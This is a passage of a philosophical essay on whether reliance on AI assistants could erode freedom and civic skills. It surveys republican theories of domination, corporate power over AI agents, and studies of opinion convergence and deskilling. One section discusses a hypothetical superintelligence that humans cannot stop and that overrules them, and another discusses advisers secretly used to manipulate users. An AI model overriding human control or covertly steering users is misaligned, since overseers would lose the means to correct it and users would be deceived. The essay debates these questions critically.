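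Luck suggests rejecting the first claim, that people should want to be free, at least if that means being as free as possible. To support this, Luck describes two futures in which humans use a friendly superintelligence to develop technologies that make them decadent and fearful, and decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the machine can act against those interests and stops the attack. The second machine dominates humanity, but the second future is clearly better.

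Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have alongside a power that would interfere only when it was right to. In the more familiar case of parents, the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing their power over their children would deprive the children of good care and intimacy, which matter more than freedom from that power. She argues that parents should still dominate their children as little as they can.

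Luck claims only that if a friendly superintelligence were the right kind of agent, anything bad about it would not be due to a loss of freedom. Luck isn't confident that it would be that kind of agent.

Luck is right that non-domination is not worth every sacrifice, and Sparrow partly agrees, since he allows that people might in some circumstances have good reason to become AI's pets. But the story about the aliens gives no reason to want a superintelligence that can overrule people about where to live and what to say. Attacking other civilisations is hardly a basic liberty, because Pettit's basic liberties are ones that everybody can exercise at once, and a machine that could only prevent atrocities would save the aliens just as well. The story does show that if nearly all of humanity wants to commit an atrocity, a check that humanity controls won't stop it.

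The comparison with God also has a weakness, because Luck's God is good by definition, whereas the machine would be good only if its builders had made it so, and nobody could correct the mistake if they hadn't. Someone can consistently hope for a perfect ruler and refuse to appoint a candidate who merely seems perfect. Parents' power over children normally ends, and Luck does not claim that adults resemble children.

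So Sparrow's claim that an unstoppable friendly machine would dominate people still holds, except perhaps for a machine that was truly unable to want to harm them. His view that this domination would be a real loss also holds. But Pettit's theory does not imply that the loss would outweigh all the benefits such a machine might bring, such as cures for diseases or an end to war, so Sparrow would need a separate argument for that.

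### Assistants with an off switch

Sparrow's argument is about a machine that nobody can stop, but most people can close an AI assistant whenever they like. The assistant that wrote the tenant's letter about the rent could have interfered, in Pettit's sense, by misdescribing the law, but the tenant could have ignored it, asked a rival assistant or called an advice line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Frank Lovett once argued that someone who can easily find another job as good as their present one probably depends on their boss too little for the boss to dominate them. By that standard, a chatbot that people use for recipes and letters does not dominate them.

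But an off switch only helps people who are in a position to use it. An employee can't switch off the AI agent that hands out the shifts, and a claimant can't switch off the system that decides on benefits. The philosopher Tom O'Shea also describes a power that comes from being able to withhold help. If nobody will drive a person with impaired mobility to the hospital, nobody has interfered with them in the usual sense, but they still depend on other people's goodwill. An assistant people couldn't manage without would give similar power to whoever could withdraw it or raise its price, which might well be the company behind it.

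Lost skills can lead to domination by making it riskier to stop using the assistant. A tenant in a dispute who can still write a decent letter loses an hour by closing the assistant, but one who no longer can, and has no one else to ask, could lose the dispute.

Off switches are also little use against influence that people don't notice, because users who trust an adviser that manipulates them have no obvious reason to switch it off. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, Queloz (2025) warns that AI advisers built around each user's aspirations may help to keep injustice in place by presenting it as a personal challenge. For example, an underpaid worker might get excellent advice on budgeting and never hear that the whole department is underpaid. Queloz wants such advisers to put non-domination first and to work by norms that the public can challenge. He also thinks that some civic burdens should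 not be personalised. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2025) is a reply from the philosopher whose design Queloz criticised. It takes up Queloz's worry that the advisers could manipulate their users "under conditions of unequal power".

### Institutions are not enough

Pettit relies on the state to protect people from one another, and on the people to protect themselves from the state. Thomas Simpson, an Oxford philosopher, argues that this cannot work by Pettit's own standards, because a people strong enough to control the state is also strong enough to dominate any individual citizen.

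Pettit imagines a slave with three masters. None is strong enough to coerce the slave alone, but any two could together. If one is ready to attack and the others are kind, the slave is at the mercy of the kind ones, since the attacker needs only one of them to join him. If all three are kind, the slave is safer, but only because of their goodwill, and Pettit says goodwill cannot make anyone free.

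Simpson's real-life version is a Dalit, a member of the caste once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. Mobs lynched Dalits for this within living memory. Suppose his neighbours have all come to reject the caste system, and he now goes to the well without worrying. By Pettit's standard he is still unfree, because only their convictions stop them from attacking him.

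Pettit needs unorganised citizens to have power, because their readiness to resist together, ultimately by revolution, keeps the state under control. So he can't reply that a crowd with no plan to act together has no power to dominate anyone. If citizens have the power to resist the state, they can also turn on a neighbour, and without it the state dominates everybody. Simpson concludes that republican freedom, as Pettit defines it, is impossible. He would drop the requirement that only outside control can make people free. In his view, people can be free even though others could harm them, provided enough of those others have the civic virtue not to. He defines civic virtue as fair-minded engagement by citizens and dedicated service by leaders, and at the very least moral resistance to the temptation to interfere with others.

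In a reply described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett distinguishes crowds that might conceivably act together from crowds that are poised to. A lecture hall full of students could throw out the professor, but they don't dominate the professor because no student expects the others to join in. If a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, the diners do dominate him, because they can count on one another and the staff to get rid of him.

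Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), a paper for a September colloquium at New York University, adds that citizens check a government by following ready-made plans, such as voting, suing and protesting. These plans don't enable them to do anything else together, just as the rules of the road let drivers avoid hitting one another but give them no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

This is a good answer to the claim that everybody always dominates everybody else, but it leaves institutions dependent on citizens. Whether a crowd is poised to act depends partly on what people expect their neighbours to tolerate, and that depends on habit and conviction as well as law. Plans for voting and suing are also no use to people who don't know how to carry them out. Pettit ends his 2024 chapter by saying that the law can't prevent domination unless people are brave, defiant about their rights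 and willing to cooperate.

Simpson mostly wants citizens who restrain themselves, and Pettit wants citizens who stand up to others. People used to being well looked after might easily keep their self-restraint but lose the ability to stand up to others, like Tocqueville's timid flock, which would not hurt anybody.

### Is being under someone's power the real complaint?

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks republicans object to the wrong thing. In his account, which Pettit's 2026 paper sets out, the basic wrong in slavery and caste is that they make one person the inferior of another. He calls this subordination. It can come from being under another person's power, having less power than others over third parties, or receiving less regard for no good reason. The people involved must register the difference in some way, and subordination can hold only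 between individual human beings.

Kolodny has two main objections to non-domination. He says republicans are "possibilists", who worry about what a master might do in some imaginary world instead of what happens in this one. He also thinks their theory makes domination inescapable, since any group of people might form a common will and turn on someone.

Pettit replies that Kolodny treats two kinds of possibility as one. A landlord who can evict a tenant at will has power over the tenant now, even if the landlord never uses it. Strangers who might one day band together against the tenant don't yet have such power. They pose only a risk of domination, which should be taken seriously in proportion to its likelihood. This seems right, and it answers both charges.

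Pettit then criticizes Kolodny's theory using Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit says that if subordination were the problem, it would be enough for Torvald to have thorough goodwill, and perhaps to regret his power. Kolodny would then have less reason to want the law changed. This objection is too quick, because even in Pettit's own summary of the theory, a weaker person who feels grateful for a stronger one's restraint is thereby subordinate. Nora would still be Torvald's inferior if she felt lucky to have him as a husband, and so would citizens who felt lucky to have their rulers. Pettit's objection works better if Nora is neither grateful nor afraid, because she would not be subordinate, but the law would still leave her dependent on Torvald's goodwill.

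The disagreement affects which objections people could raise to a powerful AI. If only human beings can be someone's superiors, people could be subordinate to those who direct a machine, but not to the machine itself. Sparrow's comparison with pets relies partly on rank, and that part would fail if Kolodny is right. The worry about a power that people cannot resist would remain. Kolodny grants that being subject to such a power may be objectionable, but he thinks being someone's inferior is more obviously wrong.

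### Two different harms

Domination depends on people's status, meaning who could interfere with them at will and whether they have any check on it, while losing civic capacity means losing an ability. Pettit's theory already distinguishes the two. He thinks we can ask whether someone else controls a person's choice only if that person is otherwise able to make it. A resident who can't follow the council's budget can't challenge it effectively, even though nobody is stopping them.

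Four imaginary towns show how the two harms can come separately or together.

| | Residents can still govern themselves | Residents have lost the ability |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can interfere with them at will** | **Domination only.** One company owns every house and can evict anyone without a reason. It never has. The tenants run a lively association and understand local politics well, but they are careful what they say about the company. | **Both.** One AI system allocates homes and benefits. It is fair and generous, but nobody can overturn its decisions. Residents have also forgotten how to organise a protest or prepare an appeal. |
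| **Nobody can** | **Neither.** Residents use AI to translate documents and take minutes. They do the arguing and deciding themselves, and they sometimes make the council back down. | **Lost capacity only.** Residents have secure homes, independent courts, fair elections and a choice of AI assistants. The assistants deal with every form and dispute, and hardly anyone could chair a meeting or explain the budget. |

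The superintelligence Sparrow describes could put people in the same position as the company town's residents immediately, before they had lost any skill. The people under Tocqueville's guardian are much more like residents of the town with both harms.

The remedies differ too. A law against eviction without cause would free the company's tenants, but it would not help people who have secure homes and cannot run a meeting. Those people need practice at running meetings, which would not protect the tenants from eviction.

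The town that has lost only its capacity is probably the least stable of the four. Its courts can act only if somebody brings a case, and its elections offer little choice if nobody can stand against the incumbents. If officials found over the years that no one challenged them, they could come to do much as they pleased without any change in the law. Domination may also wear down capacity, since tenants who fear eviction may stop speaking up. But it could instead strengthen capacity, because those tenants have an unusually good reason to organise.

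## Whose power would it be?

Tocqueville's guardian was a single state that wanted to be the only judge of its citizens' happiness. Most AI assistants come from private companies, several of which compete for users. Anyone who dislikes one assistant can cancel it and try another, whereas French peasants could not opt out of the royal administration. "Despotism" may therefore be the wrong word, unless someone behind the assistants holds a despot's power or the condition Tocqueville described can exist without a despot.

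Tocqueville thought that people who elected their guardians still lived under guardians. Similarly, someone who switches to a new assistant every month may be no better at managing without one. Subscribers do have somewhat more control than voters, because they can leave on any day without needing a majority to agree. But leaving only gives them power over a particular company, and they may still depend on assistants in general as much as before.

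The power could belong to the state, the companies that make the assistants, the AI systems themselves, or no one in particular.

### The state

A state with AI could watch its citizens far more closely than any state has before. In *AI and democracy*, an essay on how AI may change politics, the economist Lionel Page (2026) compares such a state with East Germany. Towards the end of the regime, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and roughly 190,000 informants watching a population of 16 million, or about one watcher for every 60 people. AI could monitor every citizen individually for a fraction of the cost, including their conversations with AI assistants.

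That would be despotism, but it would not be soft. People under the Stasi had good reason to be afraid, whereas Tocqueville's guardian needs no informants because hardly anybody wants to resist. A government would come closer to his picture if it used its laws or spending to influence what private assistants tell people. Users might never notice, because the advice would still come from a product they had chosen. This could only work if companies had to comply and people couldn't easily switch to an assistant outside the government's reach.

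### The companies

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, are more worried about companies. At present an online platform governs people's behaviour only while they are using it. Lazar and Cuéllar expect AI agents that search, buy, book and read messages to become "universal intermediaries", which stand between people and everything they do with digital technology. If the big platforms own these agents, those companies will be able to monitor and steer far more of people's lives than they do now.

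Suppose someone asks an agent for the local news every morning, and the company that runs it has set it to leave out council meetings because few people open those stories. The agent hasn't lied, and the user could ask for the council news at any time. But unless the user thinks to ask, the company has decided what they will hear about, and it has probably decided the same for everyone else in town.

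The company may also change hands. Lazar and Cuéllar imagine someone who knowingly befriends an AI companion. A new owner of the firm that runs it later uses the companion to secretly change the user's views. The friendship would make this easier, since people are more open to influence from those they trust. The user was safe only while the right person was in charge, like the slave of a kindly master.

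In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, Jonne Maas (2025) argues that developers already dominate users in Pettit's sense, because they hold power over users that users don't control. Maas calls the people who develop and deploy a system its "shapers", and those who use it or live with its results the "affected". The affected have to live with the shapers' decisions, and the systems are opaque, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account for a bad result. Existing social and economic structures also strengthen the shapers and make it harder for everyone else to challenge them. Maas doesn't think companies can fix this by explaining their systems better or holding a few voluntary consultations with users, since neither changes those structures.

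Her cases come from core services such as healthcare and public administration, where people can rarely choose another system. Chatbot users usually can, so Maas's argument applies to them only if leaving is hard, for example because the assistant holds years of someone's correspondence or because an employer requires it. Her argument also shows a limit of switching, since a user who objects to the missing council news can go elsewhere but can't make the company reconsider unless a great many others leave too.

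In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) makes a similar case about the algorithms behind online advertising and social media. In one example, a man shopping for an engagement ring has to use a private browser window so that adverts for rings don't appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. He changes his behaviour because of what the algorithm might do, before it has done anything. This seems a very mild kind of unfreedom, as opening a private window takes a second. Hamilton argues more convincingly that governments struggle to hold the companies behind these algorithms to account because the companies operate across borders and change their products faster than regulators can respond.

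### An adviser that works only for its user

Perhaps the answer is an assistant that takes its values from the user. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), Benjamin Lang proposes a personalised AI adviser that would help people make decisions according to their own values, whereas other advisers might come preloaded with Stoicism or utilitarianism. Because people's values change, the adviser has to decide whether to follow the user's current aspirations or hold them to a more stable standard. Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser points out where the user's stated values, hopes and behaviour don't match, and the two work through it together. This is also meant to stop anyone from hijacking the user's values.

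Lang responds to Queloz's worry about manipulation by arguing that once the adviser is paired with a user, it should take in information from that user alone. Outsiders could then influence it only through the basic commitments built into it, such as its rules of logic, standards of evidence and theory of how values change. Lang treats getting companies or states to honour this design as a separate matter, and admits that it would be hard to check whether an adviser was a "Trojan horse" for somebody else's values.

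For a republican, though, this separate matter is most of the problem. If a company could secretly break the design, users would depend on the company's goodwill. The safeguard also suits a counsellor better than an agent, because an agent that reads the news, compares prices or answers emails must take in information from other people, some of whom will want to influence it.

Queloz also doubts that a person and a machine with perfect recall can reason together as equals. In a dispute about what the person really values, the adviser could reply that the person felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. Lang agrees that this would be hard to resist, but thinks it should be, just as it would be if thirty close friends and relatives said the same, or if the person found the pattern in their own journal. The comparison with friends is weaker than it looks, because friends have separate memories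 and can disagree with one another, while the adviser alone decides which past occasions count as similar. The journal is a better comparison if the person can read the whole record and not only the adviser's summary.

The last disagreement between Lang and Queloz, over whether an adviser turns political problems into personal ones, matters most for Tocqueville's argument. Lang says this depends on the user, because someone who cares about politics could use an adviser to become more politically aware. Lang accepts most of the limits that Queloz wants to put on advisers, but says that an adviser that pressed civic duties on people who didn't share them would no longer be personalised.

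That seems right, and it shows that even a perfectly loyal adviser would not counter what Tocqueville called individualism. If it served someone absorbed in family and friends, it would help that person live an excellent private life. It would have no reason to draw them out of that life, and no company or government would be to blame.

### The AI systems

Sparrow's unstoppable superintelligence would hold power itself, but it is less clear that today's systems can dominate anyone. As Hamilton reports, the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms have no will or intentions, so they can't be dominating agents. Sparks and Jayaram even think government by algorithm could reduce domination, because it leaves less to an official's discretion, mood or pride.

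They add, however, that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials. Otherwise the algorithm may simply carry out the will of its creators. Even if a system has no will of its own, the problem of power remains, because somebody chose what the system should do and can change it. The argument would also weaken if agents came to pursue aims that nobody had given them, and nobody could stop them. As long as their makers can correct them or switch them off, most of the power over users belongs to the makers.

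### No one in particular

Halikias argues that the domination Tocqueville feared in democracies was impersonal from the start. The servant in an aristocratic household knew who the master was, and both thought the difference in rank was permanent. In a democracy the two sign a contract and regard each other as equals outside it. The servant still obeys, but neither side likes to admit it. Factory workers are in a similar position on a larger scale. A worker can leave any one employer but still needs another, and so, in Tocqueville's words, "depends in general on the master, but not on a particular master".

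Public opinion works in much the same way. People who think themselves as good as anyone else won't defer to a lord or a bishop, but for the same reason they find it hard to believe that nearly everyone else is wrong. Tocqueville wrote of the lone dissenter that the majority "does not need to constrain him; it convinces him". In Halikias's reading, the love of equality leads people into this dependence because they are so intent on refusing to obey masters that they overlook powers no one person wields, such as the market, the bureaucracy and public opinion.

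AI assistants fit this description rather well. Someone who would resent instructions from a professor or a priest may happily take them from an assistant, which has no rank and which they can dismiss. They can dismiss every other assistant too, but if landlords, employers and councils come to assume that everybody has one, they may send longer forms and set shorter deadlines, and it will become very hard to manage without any. No company would need to plan this, and competition between companies wouldn't prevent it.

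Whether reliance on AI assistants counts as despotism is partly a matter of definition. Pettit would say that nobody is dominated unless some person or group could interfere with them at will. Halikias sets Tocqueville beside writers such as Iris Marion Young, who hold that structures can dominate people too. This wider definition takes in too much, since it would cover rural people's dependence on cars, which nobody calls despotism. The word fits better if people come to depend on assistants to judge public questions, because they are then losing the means of governing themselves.

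### Do people who use the same models come to think alike?

If assistants took over the role that Tocqueville gave to public opinion, their users' ideas should grow more alike. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 247 online participants in Britain and the United States. Each wrote two short essays, one creative and one arguing a position on a question such as what students should learn at school. Some wrote alone, some had either ChatGPT or Claude, and others had both, with different jobs. For the argumentative essay, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other looked at logic and evidence.

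The researchers used another AI model to pick out three to five main points from each essay. They measured how similar in meaning different people's points were, on a scale where 1 means identical. A model also graded the essays from 1 to 5, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of human raters on a sample.

| Help with the essays | Similarity of ideas | Quality compared with writing alone |
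|---|---|---|
| None | 0.735 | – |
| One assistant | 0.748 | 0.33 points higher |
| Two assistants with different jobs | 0.737 | 0.23 points higher |

Using one assistant made people's essays better and their ideas more alike, though the rise in similarity was tiny (statistically significant, p = .033). Ideas in the two-assistant group were almost exactly as similar as those of people who wrote alone, but the difference between using one assistant and two was not significant (p = .065). Even if that difference is real, it could come from using two companies' models or from giving them different jobs. The one-assistant group also included both ChatGPT and Claude users, so the figure does not measure how similar the users of either model became.

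Political opinions did not converge in a much larger experiment. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) gave each of 4,088 Americans a chatbot from one of six companies. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals with it for an average of ten minutes. The proposals came from a set of 65 on subjects such as tax, energy, voting and chatbots themselves. The rest, a control group, chatted about travel. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after, and those who had discussed them moved by an average of 0.94 points on the American political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. Some of that movement is probably because people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice.

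The six models had very similar effects, with no significant overall difference between them. They did not bring people's opinions closer together. The standard deviation of opinion rose by about 0.1, although the difference from the control group was not significant (p = .07). Earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens discuss an issue with one another and question experts, had covered the same proposals. The chatbots tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as those discussions had. But the discussions had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, and the chatbots did not narrow it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but they did not test this.

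These results look more like individualism than a tyranny of the majority, with each person talking to their own adviser and nobody having to reach agreement with anyone else. Because the models are similar, switching may protect people from a biased company but not from an influence that all the companies' models share. Users may not want that protection anyway, and might well choose a guardian that agrees with them. In a 1,000-person experiment, *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and found them more trustworthy and competent.

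Some of the convergence people notice may be only in wording. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied code submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science website. The contestants' code had become more alike in how it was written, but Burtch found no sign that their approaches to the problems had.

Studies of ten-minute chats and five-minute essays can't show what years of use would do, especially once people start to influence one another through AI-assisted messages. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models how a slight bias could spread through a social network if the same AI edits many members' messages to each other. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) reports that opinions stayed more varied in a network of people than in one that mixed people with AI. But the experiment included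 only one run of each network, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Power to the citizens?

Page devotes half the essay to surveillance and the other half to arguing that AI could shift power towards citizens. AI spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly equally, so it should help most where one side has always known more than the other. Laypeople could question experts, customers could avoid being overcharged, and voters could check a minister's claim against the evidence and what the minister said last year. Politicians who expected to be checked might make fewer dubious claims.

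Page cites an experiment with around 3,000 participants, in which people who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true information from false. People who used ordinary internet searches improved about as much. This is good evidence that AI can inform people, but not that it informs them better than a search engine does. Page's case therefore depends on AI making it easier to check things, so that more people do it.

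His example from Brazil is more impressive. In 2016 activists launched Operação Serenata de Amor, whose software, Rosie, checks the expense claims of members of parliament and publishes the suspicious ones. Few citizens would have had the time to do this by hand. Tocqueville would also have liked the example, because the activists had formed an association and used the software to do together what none of them could easily have done alone.

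Easy access to knowledge can also free people from depending on those around them. A tenant who can't follow a lease may have to ask a favour of an educated neighbour, who might be related to the landlord. Halikias acknowledges that the impersonal market and the tutelary state may still be better than the personal hierarchies that flourish in small communities, and the same could be true of an AI assistant.

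Page's hopeful scenario requires that AI agents serve the individual user, and that competition, market forces and transparency keep companies from having much central influence over what the agents say. Lazar and Cuéllar likewise think that people would be much safer from platform-owned agents if they could switch easily and at least some agents used their power reasonably. But they doubt that such a market would last without deliberate support, because a few large platforms came to dominate earlier digital markets. They and Page therefore disagree mostly about what the market for agents will look like.

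If people can move their history and settings to a rival in an afternoon, and can see and change what their agent leaves out by default, then Page is probably right that they will gain power over companies as well as officials. If leaving means starting from nothing and hardly anyone changes the settings, Maas's account fits better, and whoever sets the defaults will have a great deal of unchecked power. Counting the companies won't show which is happening, since six rivals can still influence people in the same way.

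Halikias's impersonal dependence could survive even in the market Page hopes for, where agents are loyal, cheap and easy to replace. A voter with such an agent could quickly catch a minister in a false statement, but making the minister correct it would usually take a newspaper, an opposition party or many other voters. An agent that only ever works for one person gives that person little practice in finding such allies.

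## Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

The Tocquevillian argument depends on the assumption that people get worse at things they stop doing for themselves. Researchers have begun to test this on doctors, schoolchildren, programmers and paid online participants solving fraction problems, but hardly anyone has tested it on the skills people use as citizens.

### Lost, never learned or just not in use

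Suppose a tenant lets an assistant write all her letters to the landlord. She may once have written good letters and lost the skill, she may be nineteen and never have learned, or she may still write well but prefer to spend her time on other things. The letters look the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell from them how well she could write without the assistant.

Deskilling means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because something else does the work. Someone who has only stopped using a skill still has it when the AI assistant fails or gives bad advice. Detecting deskilling requires a different kind of study from detecting disuse.

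| What has happened | A study that could show it | What could mislead the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| People have lost a skill | Test experienced people without AI before and after a period of using it, alongside similar people who never had it | Anything else that changed over the same period |
| People never acquired the skill | Randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI, then test everyone without it, preferably weeks later | An immediate test may pick up annoyance at losing the tool |
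| People have the skill but aren't using it | Measure their effort while AI is available, then remove it and see whether they perform as well as before | Low effort can look like inability |

### Doctors on the days without AI

The main evidence that experienced people lose a skill comes from colonoscopy. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen.

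*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly to blame.

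The study had no comparison group of clinics that never got the tool, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients off their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations nearly doubled. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether the drop came from busier doctors hurrying.

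Another figure from the study makes the result harder to interpret. On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps the doctors had lost more skill than the tool could make up for. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, in which case some of the drop on days without the AI had nothing to do with skill.

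Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. They used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and then fell to 36.3% without it, but their patients had also changed, and after adjustment the before and after figures were about the same.

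This is reassuring but doesn't settle the matter. The experienced doctors' figures are uncertain enough to allow for a drop of up to about five points. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of about 17 months passed between their first and last phases. They might have been expected to improve in that time, so a flat result could mean they learned less than they would have without AI. We can't tell without a comparison group that trained with no AI.

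Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the tool. If so, the Polish doctors may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark the spot, which is closer to not using a skill than to losing it. This would be only partly comforting, since people who use AI assistants are in the same position as the Polish doctors, with the assistant always there except when it can't help.

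For now the evidence on doctors is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after their clinic introduced it. But the doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time.

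### Learners with the answer to hand

The evidence is better for people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly assign who uses AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey mathematics practice problems, then an exam without any help. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a guarded tutor that offered hints instead of answers, and some with only their notes and textbook.

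| Practised with | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues found that students with the ordinary chatbot tried to use it as a "crutch". The guarded tutor removed most of the harm, but the American broadcaster KQED reported that students who used it did no better on the exam than students who had practised on their own, even though their practice grades had more than doubled. A school that judged the tutor by practice grades would overestimate how much it helped students learn.

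Later trials of guarded tutors are a little more encouraging. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, added an AI tutor to mathematics practice software. The best results on a delayed test came when students with the tutor also had to get three answers in a row right, but even these gains were only marginally significant and mostly concerned material the students had practised. (Several companies now offer learning modes built on the same idea.)

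Adults learning on the job show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code). The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. All could search the web, and half could also ask an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which the paper gives as a 17% difference (p = .010). The AI group also hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster.

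Screen recordings suggest that the programmers with AI scored lower on the quiz because they had fewer errors to fix. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, and someone who supervises an AI programmer needs that skill most.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, who kept asking it to check and fix their code, averaged 24% and took the longest. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. The groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may simply have asked better questions.

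The programmers also had little reason to learn Trio. They received a flat fee, the researchers told them to work as fast as they could, and they knew they might never use the library again. Someone who needed it for work might have used the assistant differently. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect from AI agents, which need even less from the user than a chat assistant does.

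Short experiments can't show whether students catch up later. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students began spending far less time on problems that AI could answer, and they did worse on later questions that they answered under supervision. The drop in study time could have other causes, such as changes in schools after the pandemic, but the finding suggests that the harm seen in short trials lasts beyond a single lesson.

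Results for broader thinking skills are mixed. *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education* compared trainee teachers who used AI to prepare for class with trainees who prepared by reading. The AI group had a better attitude to learning but designed worse lessons, and using AI only marginally affected their awareness of critical thinking. The study did not assign trainees at random. *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review by Microsoft, which sells AI to schools, concludes that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking when students use them without safeguards. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between longer and shorter periods of use. This doesn't support the idea that effects build up over time, but it doesn't rule it out either, because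 few studies last long enough to tell.

AI can also help people acquire a skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with an AI tool later did better colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without one. Only six doctors took part, so the difference may come from the individuals rather than the training. But the effect is plausible, because a tool that marks a growth on the screen shows a beginner what a growth looks like. A chatbot that just gives the answer to a fractions problem doesn't show a student how to work it out.

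### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI also affects people's willingness to keep trying at something they can't do. In three experiments with 1,222 Americans, they gave some participants a GPT-5 assistant for a series of problems, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and they lost no money for skipping or answering incorrectly.

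| Experiment | Last problems solved, after AI / never had AI | Last problems skipped, after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably larger than the real effect. The researchers removed people who couldn't solve basic fractions, but participants with the assistant could pass that check by copying its answers, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing participants before the assistant was available, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6.

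These participants can't have forgotten fractions in fifteen minutes. They had missed some practice, and perhaps doing the work themselves now felt slow. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get used to answers in seconds find unaided work harder, which makes them more likely to ask for help next time. If so, the participants first became less willing to use the skill, and would lose the skill itself later, if at all. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

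In the second experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 77% for the group that never had the assistant. People who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89%, even though they and the group without it had both done the same problems unaided. The most likely explanation is that abler or keener people chose to ignore it. Similar self-selection could account for some of the gap between hints and answers. It also means that the similar scores of the hint group and the group without the assistant do not show that hints are harmless.

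### What brain recordings and surveys can show

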